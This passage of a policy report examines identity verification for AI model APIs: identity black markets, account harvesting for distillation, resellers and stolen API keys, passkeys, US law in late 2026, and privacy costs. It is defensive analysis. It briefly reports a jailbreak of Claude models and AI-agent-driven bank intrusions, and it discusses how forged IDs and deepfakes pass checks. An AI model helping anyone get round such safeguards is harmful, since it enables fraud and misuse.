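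Governments can change these prices without any effort by AI providers. In April 2025, Britain passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that supply this market. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, vendors suspended verifications with Russian numbers, although vendors operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

### What accounts and people cost

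Prices for accounts that have passed an identity check are much less certain. Okta contacted a seller who wanted $40 for a new account at an AI video service. At that price, an account with our harvester's yield would add 6 cents to each request. But the seller had a history of cheating customers and the offer was a ruse, so $40 is what a fraudster thought someone might pay. The service also offered a free trial, and nothing in the advertisement indicated that the account had passed an ID check.

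The illustrative $30 is based on a figure in Qian for Worldcoin, not AI accounts. Worldcoin scans people's irises and gives each person a digital credential. Dealers collected scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30. This is still useful evidence because each person was meant to get only one Worldcoin credential. If people will hand over their only credential for a small sum, one buyer can collect thousands even when the uniqueness test is perfect.

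A verified Claude account could cost more than that, because the applicant needs a government ID and must let a company photograph their face, which some people would refuse to do for a stranger. It could also cost less, because the applicant can do this at home on a phone. According to Qian, recruiters also travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to find people who will complete checks in person.

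The price does not include what the hired person may lose. Qian warns that whoever holds the person's face and documents can reuse them to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes, and that the hired person may then face the legal consequences. Stricter checks can therefore increase demand for the identities of people who are already poor.

### How often forgeries pass

An operator who doesn't want to hire people can try to forge identity documents instead. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported on a service that sold computer-generated images of ID documents for $15, and a reporter used one to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. One success doesn't show how often these forgeries pass. If half of them passed, a usable identity would cost $30 on average, and if one in ten passed, it would cost $150.

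Researchers have run controlled tests on parts of an identity check. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a test of 82 programs from 45 developers that try to tell a real face from a fake one in ordinary images. NIST tried nine kinds of deception, including masks and photographs held up to the camera. Some programs caught two or three kinds well, but none caught all nine. An attacker who knew which program a provider used could look for a kind of deception it misses.

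*Seeing is Living?* (2022), by Changjiang Li and colleagues, tested commercial liveness services against deepfakes. Most had no defence designed for deepfakes, and the defences that did exist could catch a high-quality fake but miss a low-quality one. Deepfakes and detectors have both changed a great deal since, so the study is better evidence that liveness tests can miss deepfakes than of how often they do so today.

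Neither test covers a whole check like Anthropic's, which combines a document, a live selfie and the account's history. Qian reports that forged IDs and deepfakes have passed checks on major platforms, but doesn't say how many others failed. OpenAI and Anthropic don't give error rates on their help pages either. The value of *c* for a forged identity is therefore largely a guess.

An imperfect identity check can be a much better defence against someone harvesting accounts at scale than its error rate suggests. Suppose a check stops 90% of forgeries. A misuser who needs one account would get through after about ten attempts on average. A harvester who needs 24,000 accounts would have to make about 240,000 attempts, of which 216,000 would fail. The provider would almost certainly notice that many rejected documents, and it could study them for shared templates, cameras or faces.

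### Five ways to raise the bill

A provider can try to make each identity more expensive by asking for stronger evidence. An honest customer needs one identity and a harvester needs thousands, so the extra cost falls mostly on the harvester. But honest customers also give up time and privacy, and some people have no suitable document. The provider can choose only which evidence to accept, not the black-market price of an identity.

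Okta, which sells passkey logins, recommends requiring a *passkey*, a login secret that stays on the customer's device. It has not yet seen one in any sign-up fraud it tracks, but it concedes that a passkey won't stop a determined person. A passkey proves that the customer has a particular device, but it doesn't prove that the customer doesn't already have an account. One phone can usually hold passkeys for many accounts, so requiring them may slow automated sign-ups more than it limits accounts per person.

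Reducing the number of accounts per person has a more predictable effect. Under OpenAI's old 90-day rule, one ID could verify four organizations in nine months. The current limit is one, which raises a harvester's identity cost per request from 1.1 cents to 4.5 cents in our example. The limit also burdens companies that keep separate organizations for testing and live use, and freelancers who work for several clients.

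Lower limits for new accounts work well against a harvester that needs many requests quickly. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests in a day through about 3,500 accounts. If each new account could send only 50 a day, it would have needed about 60,000 accounts to send that many. But some other campaigns averaged only 6 to 26 requests per account per day, so this limit wouldn't have affected them. Operators can also open accounts months in advance and let them age, as Okta describes. A start-up whose app becomes popular in its first week can't prepare this way, and would have to ask for an exception on its busiest day.

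A refundable deposit costs fraudsters far more than honest customers, who get it back. Suppose a provider holds $100 for a year and keeps it if the account proves fraudulent. At a 5% rate, an honest customer loses $5 in interest. A harvester who loses 24,000 accounts forfeits $2.4 million, which adds 15 cents to each request, more than three times what the $30 identities add.

A deposit is harder to justify for a student in a country where $100 is a week's wages. It would mostly deter operators who spend their own money, since someone who pays with a stolen card leaves the loss to the cardholder or the bank. It would also give the provider a financial reason to judge accounts fraudulent, so customers would want an independent appeal before trusting the provider with that decision.

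Faster bans directly reduce the yield, and the operator loses more if they have paid in advance. For example, an operator might use a $30 identity to open a $200 Claude Max plan that is worth $3,000 a month at API prices. If the account lasts the month, the operator pays less than 8 cents for each dollar of usage. If Anthropic bans it after three days, the operator has paid $230 for about $300 of usage and can no longer undercut the official price by much.

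To ban accounts sooner, though, a provider has to act on less evidence. Suppose it has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent ones. If the detector wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand, the provider bans 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones. If acting sooner raises that rate to one in a hundred, it bans 100,000 honest accounts and the same number of fraudulent ones. Slowing down suspicious accounts while someone investigates would reduce how much the fraudulent ones can harvest, with less harm to honest users.

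None of these measures raises the price of a stolen API key, since the thief uses an identity that someone else has already paid for. For accounts that the operator opens itself, reducing the yield from each account seems more effective than making identities more expensive, particularly if it's done by linking related accounts. More expensive identities still help, because the operator then loses more money with each ban.

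### When one identity is enough

A lone misuser needs only one identity and so pays only *c*. Even a $300 identity is cheap for someone planning to rob a bank. The provider can hope that an identity check deters such people, excludes them from something they can't get elsewhere, or helps investigators find them afterwards.

These effects depend on who is misusing the model. The Tumbler Ridge perpetrator kept using ChatGPT through a second account. A strict limit of one verified account per person might have prevented that, because a person with no criminal contacts may not know where to get another ID. A professional criminal would know where to get one, and would have good reason to use it instead of their own.

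CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) linked the autumn 2026 intrusions at South Korean banks to an attacker who used ARTEX, an open-source program that looks for weaknesses in a network and tries to break in. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so its user has to connect it to one.

The attacks ran from late September to early October. The attacker targeted at least nine banks, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). At one bank the attacker got into a service that brokers use to track loan applications, and at another into a system for employees' mobile work. Smalley (2026) reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the data of at least 68,000 people leaked from at least seven institutions.

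Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told reporters that AI had allowed "one human to target many customers in a very short period of time". This is a problem for any defence based on counting accounts, because a single account can now direct software that does the work of several people. One identity can therefore do more harm than before without costing more.

### What exclusion would have achieved

The attacker mainly ran ARTEX on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a Chinese model. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, adds that the attacker used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 for further sessions in Claude Code. Claude Code can send requests to other companies' models, so its presence doesn't prove that Claude helped with the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes it is unclear which model powered the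 attacker's other sessions.

CrowdStrike reported that the attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. If a Claude model answered, and if the attacker was in China as CrowdStrike suspects, Anthropic's country restrictions failed. But even a perfect restriction probably wouldn't have stopped the intrusions, because the attacker did the main work with a model Anthropic doesn't control.

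Restricting ARTEX itself came too late. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, stopped releasing it publicly after the attacks (The Straits Times, *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack*, 2026). The FBI still warned on 13 November that criminals were misusing it. Copies and commercial versions were still circulating, and some break-ins took less than three hours (송, *FBI, AI 해킹도구 ARTEX 악용 경보…저장소 내려도 포크·상용판이 계속 돈다*, 2026). Excluding a lone misuser from a closed model helps most when that model can do something the open alternatives can't, and the attacker here apparently didn't need such a model.

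### What identified the suspect

CrowdStrike traced the attacks to one network address. The server there hosted ARTEX and had a folder open to anyone on the internet. A document in that folder led to a second server in Hong Kong, which also had open folders. These contained the attacker's Claude Code conversations and ARTEX settings. In one conversation, the user asked for a CV and supplied personal details, including an age of 26 and a home in Guangdong province.

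If the attacker typed genuine background details into the tool they used for the crime, fear of being identified did little to deter them, and they might have shown a passport too. If the details are false, the attacker was already willing to use another identity and could have tried to do the same at an ID check.

The identification is also weaker than many headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* that a date of birth elsewhere in the conversations didn't match the stated age, and that CrowdStrike could not firmly connect the details to the attacker. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. A man who answered the phone at a number from the report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. By 8 October the South Korean authorities had not identified anyone.

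An identity register might have added nothing here, as Avis argues, but investigators can't count on attackers being so careless. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes another campaign against government and financial systems that investigators found in June through an open folder. But cases like these are more likely to become public because the attackers left their files exposed.

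Attackers usually go unidentified. South Korean financial companies reported 18 suspected overseas attacks between 2024 and early October 2026, and the attackers remain unknown in 16 of them, according to The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). The other two were by ransomware groups, which often name themselves when they demand payment. When investigators have so few other leads, a verified customer record could be valuable even if it were sometimes false, because a borrowed identity might still lead them to the person who lent it and then to the recruiter.

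CrowdStrike thinks the attacker in this case probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. If so, DeepSeek's records would identify only the reseller's account. To find the customer, investigators would need the reseller's own records, which might not contain a name.

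## Keeping approved access from being lent, resold or stolen

A reseller or harvester doesn't have to forge an identity if someone who has passed the checks will share an account. Whether the engineer at the homework company lends an API key to a friend, sells it to a transfer station or loses it to malware, OpenAI sees a valid key from a verified company.

The defence depends on whether the engineer wants to keep the other person out. A victim of theft wants to, and will put up with extra steps at sign-in, but someone who lends or sells access can pass on any password, device or code that OpenAI supplies. Lending and resale differ mainly in volume. A friend who borrows a key for an evening leaves almost no trace, while a reseller's transfer station may use it around the clock for dozens of strangers.

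### How a passkey works

People can give away a password by typing it into a convincing copy of a website. With a *passkey*, they never send the website a secret. When a customer registers a passkey with OpenAI, their device creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key, and sends OpenAI only the public one.

At each sign-in, OpenAI sends a random number called a challenge, and the browser adds the address of the website that sent it. The customer approves the sign-in with a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint. The device then uses the private key to sign the challenge and the address, and OpenAI checks the signature with the public key. A fake page has a different address, so the device finds no matching passkey and signs nothing. A thief who records a signature can't reuse it, because the next challenge will be different.

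A *hardware-backed* passkey stays inside one physical device, often a small security key that plugs into a USB port or taps against a phone. Many people instead use a password manager that copies their passkeys to all their devices, so a thief who breaks into the password manager may get the passkeys too. Mobile ID World's *OpenAI Adds Smartphone Passkeys and Custom YubiKeys for ChatGPT Account Protection* says that the private key never leaves the user's device, but this is strictly true only of passkeys that aren't copied this way.

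### OpenAI's requirement for trusted members

In April 2026 OpenAI added an optional setting for ChatGPT accounts that replaces passwords with passkeys or security keys. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) required individual members of its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity who used the most permissive models to turn it on by 1 June. Since 1 September, a stricter rule has required individual members to use the setting with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't do this get only standard ChatGPT access.

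The setting also blocks some ways of bypassing a passkey. An attacker who controls a customer's email or phone number can often reset a password, so OpenAI turns off recovery by email and text message. Customers who lose their passkeys need a recovery key they saved earlier, and OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes a 48-hour wait before the account unlocks. The wait gives the real owner time to notice a thief. OpenAI's support staff can't restore access for someone who has lost both their passkeys and their recovery key.

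Organizations may instead attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing. OpenAI doesn't offer the setting for accounts that a company manages centrally, so in those cases it relies on the company's word.

### What a passkey leaves open

A passkey shows that someone with the right device signed in, but that person may not be the one on the ID. A member who wants to sell access can mail the buyer their security key. They may be able to keep their own key, because OpenAI requires at least two sign-in methods and the second could be a key the buyer owns. The member can also sign in normally and run a program that forwards other people's requests.

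A provider could make it harder to lend or resell approved access by asking for a new selfie from time to time and comparing it with the first. A lender would then have to be available whenever the provider asked. Recruiters who hire people to pass identity checks would have to keep paying them for as long as the account was in use. If a recruit charges $30 for the first check and $5 for each weekly selfie, an account that lasts ten weeks costs the recruiter $80. But honest customers would have to take selfies just as often.

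A passkey protects only the sign-in. Afterwards, the browser stores a *session token*, a string that keeps the customer signed in, and a thief who uses malware to copy it may get in without the passkey. OpenAI shortens sessions for this reason and also lets members see and end active sessions.

API keys are a larger gap, because software uses them when nobody is present to touch a device. According to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, customers couldn't automate their work if OpenAI required a touch before every API request, but if it requires only one, anyone who copies the resulting credential can use it without the passkey.

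### How stolen keys reach resellers

Unit 42, the research and incident-response team at security firm Palo Alto Networks, has handled a growing number of cases in which criminals stole API keys and ran up large bills. In some, the customer had accidentally exposed a key and attackers were using it in a transfer station within minutes. The charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone noticed. Unit 42 traced some of the traffic to servers running new-api, the relay software that many stations use.

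Thieves find some keys in public code or badly secured file shares. They steal others through malicious packages of shared code that programmers download and build into their own software. Unit 42 describes packages that steal credentials from each programmer's computer and then infect whatever that programmer publishes next. Thieves also steal developers' whole accounts, which are more useful than a single key because the thief can create new keys, remove spending limits and switch off alerts to the owner.

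Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect against this kind of theft, and the article promotes several of them. The cases come from organizations that needed Unit 42's help, so they are better evidence of how costly a theft can be than of how often thefts happen. Even so, the article is consistent with what Qian and Google have reported about stolen access in the reseller market.

Unit 42 adds that victims have little chance of recovering the money. Providers therefore have less reason than banks to catch theft quickly. Under American law, a consumer can lose at most $50 on a stolen credit card, and the bank bears most of the rest. A provider that had to refund charges far above a customer's normal spending would have a strong reason to stop them sooner.

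### Limiting what a copied key can do

One remedy is to make credentials expire. Okta calls permanent API keys "the currency of the gray market" and recommends that a customer's software exchange a stored secret for a token that works only briefly and only for certain tasks. A token that leaks into a log file soon stops working. But a thief who copies the stored secret can keep requesting new tokens. Customers can avoid storing a secret if their cloud platform certifies the identity of the machine making the request.

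Attackers can also use a stolen token heavily before it expires. Unit 42 estimates that transfer stations can run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees a day. At $240,000 a day, for example, a stolen token that lasts an hour could cost its owner $10,000.

A stronger method is to *bind* the credential to a machine, which must then sign each request with a private key, much as a passkey does but without a person approving it. If the key is kept in a secure chip, a thief who copies the credential cannot use it on another machine. This solves much of Forrester's dilemma for theft, although customers would have to change their software and some small programs run on machines without such a chip.

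*Network restrictions* have a similar effect. If the homework company restricts its key to its own server's address, a thief elsewhere can't use it. A willing seller could still forward strangers' requests through that server. OpenAI allows API use of GPT-6 Cyber only from approved addresses, so an employee who resold access would have to send the traffic through the employer's network, where colleagues might notice.

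*Spending caps* limit the loss when other defences fail. Suppose the homework company normally spends $200 a day and sets a daily cap of $600. If nobody notices a theft for five days, the bill for those days can't exceed $3,000. The homework app will probably stop working once the thief has used up the day's allowance, which inconveniences pupils but draws attention to the problem. Since a thief with an administrator's account can raise the cap, the provider should ask for a passkey before accepting the change.

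The controls vary in how well they work when the account holder is willing:

| Control | Holder lends or resells access | Someone steals access |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-backed passkey | Holder can hand over the device or forward requests | Stops phishing, but not copied sessions or API keys |
| Short-lived credential | Holder's software renews it | Limits how long a copy works |
| Credential bound to a machine | Holder can forward requests through the machine | Makes a copy useless elsewhere |
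| Network restriction | Holder can forward requests from an approved address | Blocks use from other addresses |
| Spending cap | Works only if the provider sets it | Limits the bill |
| Repeated selfie | Holder must stay available | Can stop a thief who has taken over the account |

When approved users choose to lend or resell their access, the provider depends mostly on the limits it sets and on noticing unusual use. Both are less effective when an intermediary sits between the provider and the customer.

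### What intermediaries could contribute

CNAS sorts the evidence of harvesting into what customers ask, who they are, where their requests come from and how they behave over time. A cloud provider can see all of this for its own customers. When a router such as OpenRouter sends requests under its own credentials, only the router can connect a request to a customer, and CNAS points out that the router has no obligation to share that information. If a harvester runs routing software on its own machines, there is no outside company to ask for it.

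A provider could require clouds and routers to identify their own customers before offering its models. OpenAI could impose this requirement when it reviews services that resell direct access to its models, as its rule of 20 November provides. The provider would have to audit the checks, because a router earns money from every request and has little reason to turn customers away. It could also limit a router's total traffic when too much of it looks abusive, though this would restrict honest customers too.

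The router could also pass along a label for each customer, like OpenAI's safety identifier, so that Anthropic could block one harvester without blocking the whole router. This too depends on how well the router checks its customers.

Providers could also tell each other whom they have banned. If Anthropic closes a harvester's accounts, the harvester can apply to OpenAI, which may not know about the ban. CNAS proposes a forum in which companies exchange *hashes*, short codes that a program calculates from a piece of data. Two companies that hold the same email address get the same code, so they can find the match without revealing the address. Technology companies already do this with terrorist images and videos.

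Hashes do a poor job of hiding data that has few possible values. A nine-digit passport number has only a billion, so anyone who obtained the list could hash every number and look for matches. To prevent this, the companies would need to mix in a secret kept by a trusted party. Hashes of prompts have a different weakness, which is that changing one word completely changes an ordinary hash. Some hashes tolerate small edits, but a harvester can rewrite its prompts more thoroughly.

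American companies are also unsure what information they can legally share. Competitors who agree to turn away the same customer could be accused of an illegal boycott. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, but it isn't clear that fake accounts count as cyber threats. The Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but the scope of that exception is unsettled. CNAS wants the government to issue guidance on both questions.

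Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already share some information, but xAI, which makes the Grok models, was not a member in June. A harvester whom the members had banned could still go to xAI, which might not know about the ban.

### Cost, competition and confidentiality

Intermediaries have reasons to resist these duties, starting with cost. If a router keeps 5% of what customers spend, it earns 50 cents a month from a customer who spends $10, so a $2 identity check would take four months to pay for itself. Many customers would leave before then. The router could check only customers who spend heavily or want restricted models. But someone could then open thousands of small accounts without being checked, so the router would also have to limit how much all unchecked accounts can send in total.

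A router that checks everyone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Voluntary promises probably won't solve this, because the strictest company pays for checks that its rivals avoid. A provider can apply the same contract to every reseller of its own models, but only a government can apply one rule to all providers. Cloud companies also risk losing customers to the companies whose models they offer, which sell directly too. If Amazon gave Anthropic its customers' names, Anthropic could approach them itself. This problem is easier to solve, since using labels instead of names would mostly prevent it.

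Confidentiality may be the most serious objection, since cloud companies promise customers that the model's maker won't see their prompts. A hospital may have chosen Amazon for that reason. CNAS would limit sharing to account details, network addresses, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts. Amazon can also investigate suspicious customers itself and share only its conclusions. That protects the hospital, but it makes Anthropic depend on Amazon, which has less to lose if someone copies Claude. Amazon hosts models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, three of the companies Anthropic accuses of harvesting.

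### The law in December 2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to keep a written programme for identifying their foreign customers, the closest the United States has come to a general customer-identification rule. The duty would also have covered American resellers, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. Comments closed that April. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted, and there is no sign that Commerce has since completed or formally withdrawn it.

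The proposal rested on a 2021 presidential order on malicious cyber activity and President Biden's 2023 order on AI, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, but the 2021 order would still support a rule on identifying customers.

Such a rule might not cover an ordinary model API anyway. The definition quoted in Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) covers services on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined", but a customer who sends text to Claude is using a program that Anthropic has chosen. An Amazon account would probably count, because the customer can use it to rent servers as well as to use Claude. The rule could also have reached resellers' suppliers. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce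 Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, thought the definition would include proxy services and content delivery networks, and warned that the requirements could be burdensome.

The *Remote Access Security Act* would extend export controls to people who use controlled technology over the internet. According to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, the House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August. CNAS says the act would let the Commerce Department regulate access through model APIs as well as rented computers. Commerce would then have to write the rules. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

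Commerce has meanwhile used its existing powers to regulate rented computing. Under a rule in force since 19 November, a data centre may need a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). This could make it harder for a harvester to train a model on rented American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes controls on chips and servers but does not mention buying answers from a finished model.

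A White House memo of 23 April 2026 accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. It commits the administration to helping companies defend themselves but doesn't require providers to check anyone. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act*, which would have the State Department publish a list of the organizations responsible and would authorize sanctions against them. The bill had not become law when CNAS urged Congress to pass it in June.

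Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that the US government calls it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing, but a malicious attack when Chinese companies train on American models' outputs. The objection is strongest against a law that treats the training itself as theft. It is weaker against a law that bans fraudulent accounts, which would not have to decide which companies may train on which material.

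China's August 2023 registration rules for AI services also work against resellers, at least on paper. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned people that third-party access to American models could expose their data, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. The ministry mentioned weak encryption and sellers who substitute one model for another. Providers make similar complaints about resellers, but warning customers does not by itself shut down resellers.

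| Measure | Status | Effect on model APIs |
|---|---|---|
| US fraud and computer-crime laws | In force | Cover stolen keys and cards, and probably false identities |
| Chinese registration rules | In force | Make many transfer stations illegal in China |
| US rule on remote use of advanced chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | Aimed at chips and servers |
| White House memo of 23 April 2026 | Current policy | Creates no duty to identify customers |
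| US customer-identification rule for clouds | Proposed in 2024, not enacted | Would cover cloud accounts, but probably not a plain model API |
| *Remote Access Security Act* | Passed the House, not enacted | Would let Commerce write rules |
| *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act* | Passed a House committee, not enacted | Would support sanctions on harvesters |

None of the US measures in force requires OpenAI or Anthropic to ask API customers for ID. Their checks are company policy, and either company could relax them at any time.

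### Whether existing powers are enough

In their 23 November article on the reseller market, Dagher, Xiao and Feldman claim that "Washington has the tools to go after them." The claim is strongest for resellers who use stolen keys or cards. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may break the main American law against computer hacking. Victims can also sue, as Microsoft did in December 2024. It sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Customers used that access to make sexual deepfakes. Resellers like these are hard to bring to court because many are abroad. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain, and China has no extradition treaty with the United States.

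A criminal case is weaker against an account holder who gave a real name, paid the bill and then shared the login. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the "exceeds authorized access" clause of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using access they are entitled to for a forbidden purpose. The provider can close such an account for breach of contract, but a prosecutor would probably need evidence of a lie or a theft.

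Export law is even more doubtful. Commerce can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which means American firms need a licence to send it controlled goods. But CNAS wrote on 2 June that Commerce did not treat answers from a model API as a controlled item, so a listed reseller might still be able to buy them lawfully. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that both companies had confirmed supplying Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. If American companies may sell directly to firms like these, export law can't do much against a reseller that serves them.

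Ten days after CNAS wrote this, the government used export law to restrict who could use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, reports that a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards, prompted the restrictions and that Amazon had alerted the government. Commerce relied partly on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether letting someone use a hosted model is an export. If the government is reading the law correctly, it may already have much of the power that the *Remote Access Security Act* would give it. That would support Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, but a reseller's lawyer could raise the same doubts as the essay.

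Sanctions are a surer route. The president can use an existing emergency-powers law to bar Americans from dealing with a named foreign company. Just Security recommends this as part of a gradual escalation of "established legal authorities", and CNAS would start with resellers before moving on to AI developers. Both proposals require a new presidential order. Under a full blocking order, American hosting companies and software platforms would have to drop a named reseller, and so would American issuers of the stablecoins that many services accept. Payments in yuan through WeChat would be harder to stop.

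A sanctioned operator can also return under another name. CNAS suggests telling providers to look closely at any new intermediary that shares servers, staff or payment channels with a banned one. This is the same account linking that makes bans costly for harvesters, applied to companies. This scrutiny would help against a large business with a reputation to protect, but many resellers are small and have little to lose. CloseAI, a Chinese reseller that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

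## Privacy, wrongful refusals and proof of uniqueness without a name

Providers check identities because of misusers, resellers and harvesters, but most people who show an ID are probably honest. They hand over a picture of the document and often one of their face, and the check firmly links their legal name to whatever they ask through the account.

### What honest customers give up

A provider usually knows a customer's email address and payment card, but a passport identifies the person much more reliably. By default, OpenAI keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs can include what customers write, unless OpenAI has approved the customer for an exemption. A developer who tests an app by asking about her own illness may leave a record that OpenAI could connect to her passport for up to a month.

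OpenAI reserves the right to keep the logs longer if the law requires it. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order stopped applying to new output that September. Anthropic promises not to train models on verification data or share it for marketing, but it too makes an exception for valid legal demands.

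OpenAI does not state on its verification page how long ID images are kept, and Anthropic states only that it sets the period. The most specific wording comes from the privacy policy of Persona, which both companies have used, as quoted by a developer in the OpenAI forum post *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*. Persona promised to destroy its scans of face geometry when the check was complete or within three years of the person's last contact with Persona, depending on its client's instructions. The quoted passage gives no period for ID images, so the developer's conclusion that Persona keeps them indefinitely is a guess.

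For age checks, by contrast, Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail from an outside company, Yoti, which deletes the selfie and the document as soon as it has checked the customer's age, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*. Deletion is harder to combine with a limit of one account per person than with a one-time age check, because the provider must keep some record of everyone it has verified to recognize them if they return. That record could still contain much less information than a photograph of a passport.

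Leaks of identity-check images are serious because people can't change their faces the way they can change a password. Other services have already had such leaks. In October 2025 the chat service Discord reported that attackers had broken into an outside customer-service firm and might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the users had sent to appeal decisions about their age. Three months earlier, Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated, leaked about 72,000 images. About 13,000 of them were selfies and ID photographs that Tea had collected for sign-up checks and promised to delete after verification.

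The Discord case is the closer parallel because Anthropic's staff also look at verification records when they review appeals. Anyone who took over a reviewer's login might see the images, even though Anthropic keeps no copy of its own.

One user in the forum thread argued that OpenAI's check may break European data-protection law. The law gives special protection to face data that a company uses to identify someone, and the usual legal ground for processing it is explicit, freely given consent. Consent is hardly free if users have no other way to access the model. The user was not a lawyer, and a provider might rely on a different legal ground. Still, offering an alternative to the face scan would resolve the objection.

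### Who gets refused by mistake

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees often struggle to get or keep one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts temporary paper IDs, so a customer who has just lost a driving licence and has no passport must wait for the new card. OpenAI also lists a mismatch between the document and the account among its common reasons for refusal. This can affect people who have recently changed their name, because their passport, bank card and company record may not match.

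Other people have the right document but fail the face match. In 2024 Kaniz Fatima, Michael Schuckers and colleagues published a test of five commercial identity-check services on 3,991 people. Two services treated all demographic groups about equally, but one of them rejected about 10.5% of genuine applicants. A third service rejected Black applicants and people with darker skin more often than others.

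At a false rejection rate of 10.5%, a provider that checked a million honest customers would wrongly reject 105,000 of them on the first attempt. If retries were independent, only about 0.1% would fail three times in a row (0.105³ ≈ 0.0012). Retries are not independent, though, because some causes of failure persist. Better lighting can fix a blurry picture, but it won't help a customer who no longer resembles a nine-year-old passport photograph. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives failure rates by group on its help pages.

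A search for repeat applicants can also wrongly match two strangers. NIST, the US standards institute, tested 189 face-recognition programs in 2019 and found that, when they compared one face with another, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others. Rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although several programs from China did well on East Asian faces. The search described earlier, through five million stored faces, produced five false matches for each new applicant. For someone from a group with ten times the error rate, it would produce 50, and the provider might wrongly conclude that the applicant already had an account. NIST found no detectable difference of this kind in some search programs, so a provider can avoid much of the problem by choosing carefully.

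Customers have also reported failures unrelated to their documents. The forum thread *Callback from Persona ID check does not reach OpenAI* is about customers who passed Persona's check without OpenAI's system recording it. Someone replied with an offer to have support staff review the ID manually, but OpenAI no longer allows manual reviews and gives no further details about individual decisions. One German customer had paid a year in advance for a chatbot service built on OpenAI's models, then found that the newer models required a check and was left with the older ones. These complaints can't show how common such failures are.

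OpenAI has a reason to say little about refusals, since a forger could use a detailed explanation to improve the next attempt. But silence mainly hurts people who made an innocent mistake, because a forger with hundreds of documents can learn by trial and error. OpenAI could at least tell customers whether the problem was the photograph, the document or the account, without revealing how it scores risk.

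### How a personhood credential works

Much of this exposure comes from checking legal identity when the provider needs less information. To enforce one account per person, a provider only needs to know whether the person already has an account. Adler and colleagues' personhood credentials can show this without revealing who the person is.

Suppose Marta wants a Claude account. She first enrols with an *issuer*, which might be a government agency. The issuer checks that she is a real person and has not already received a credential. Her phone then creates a private key, *s*, and a matching public key, which the issuer adds to its list of valid keys. She enrols only once and can then use the credential at many services.

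When Marta signs up for Claude, her phone sends Anthropic a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows the recipient that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that she knows the private key for one of the public keys on the list. If the list has ten million keys, Anthropic learns only that she is one of ten million people.

Her phone also calculates a pseudonym, which cryptographers call a *nullifier*:

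*n* = *H*(*s*, "Anthropic")

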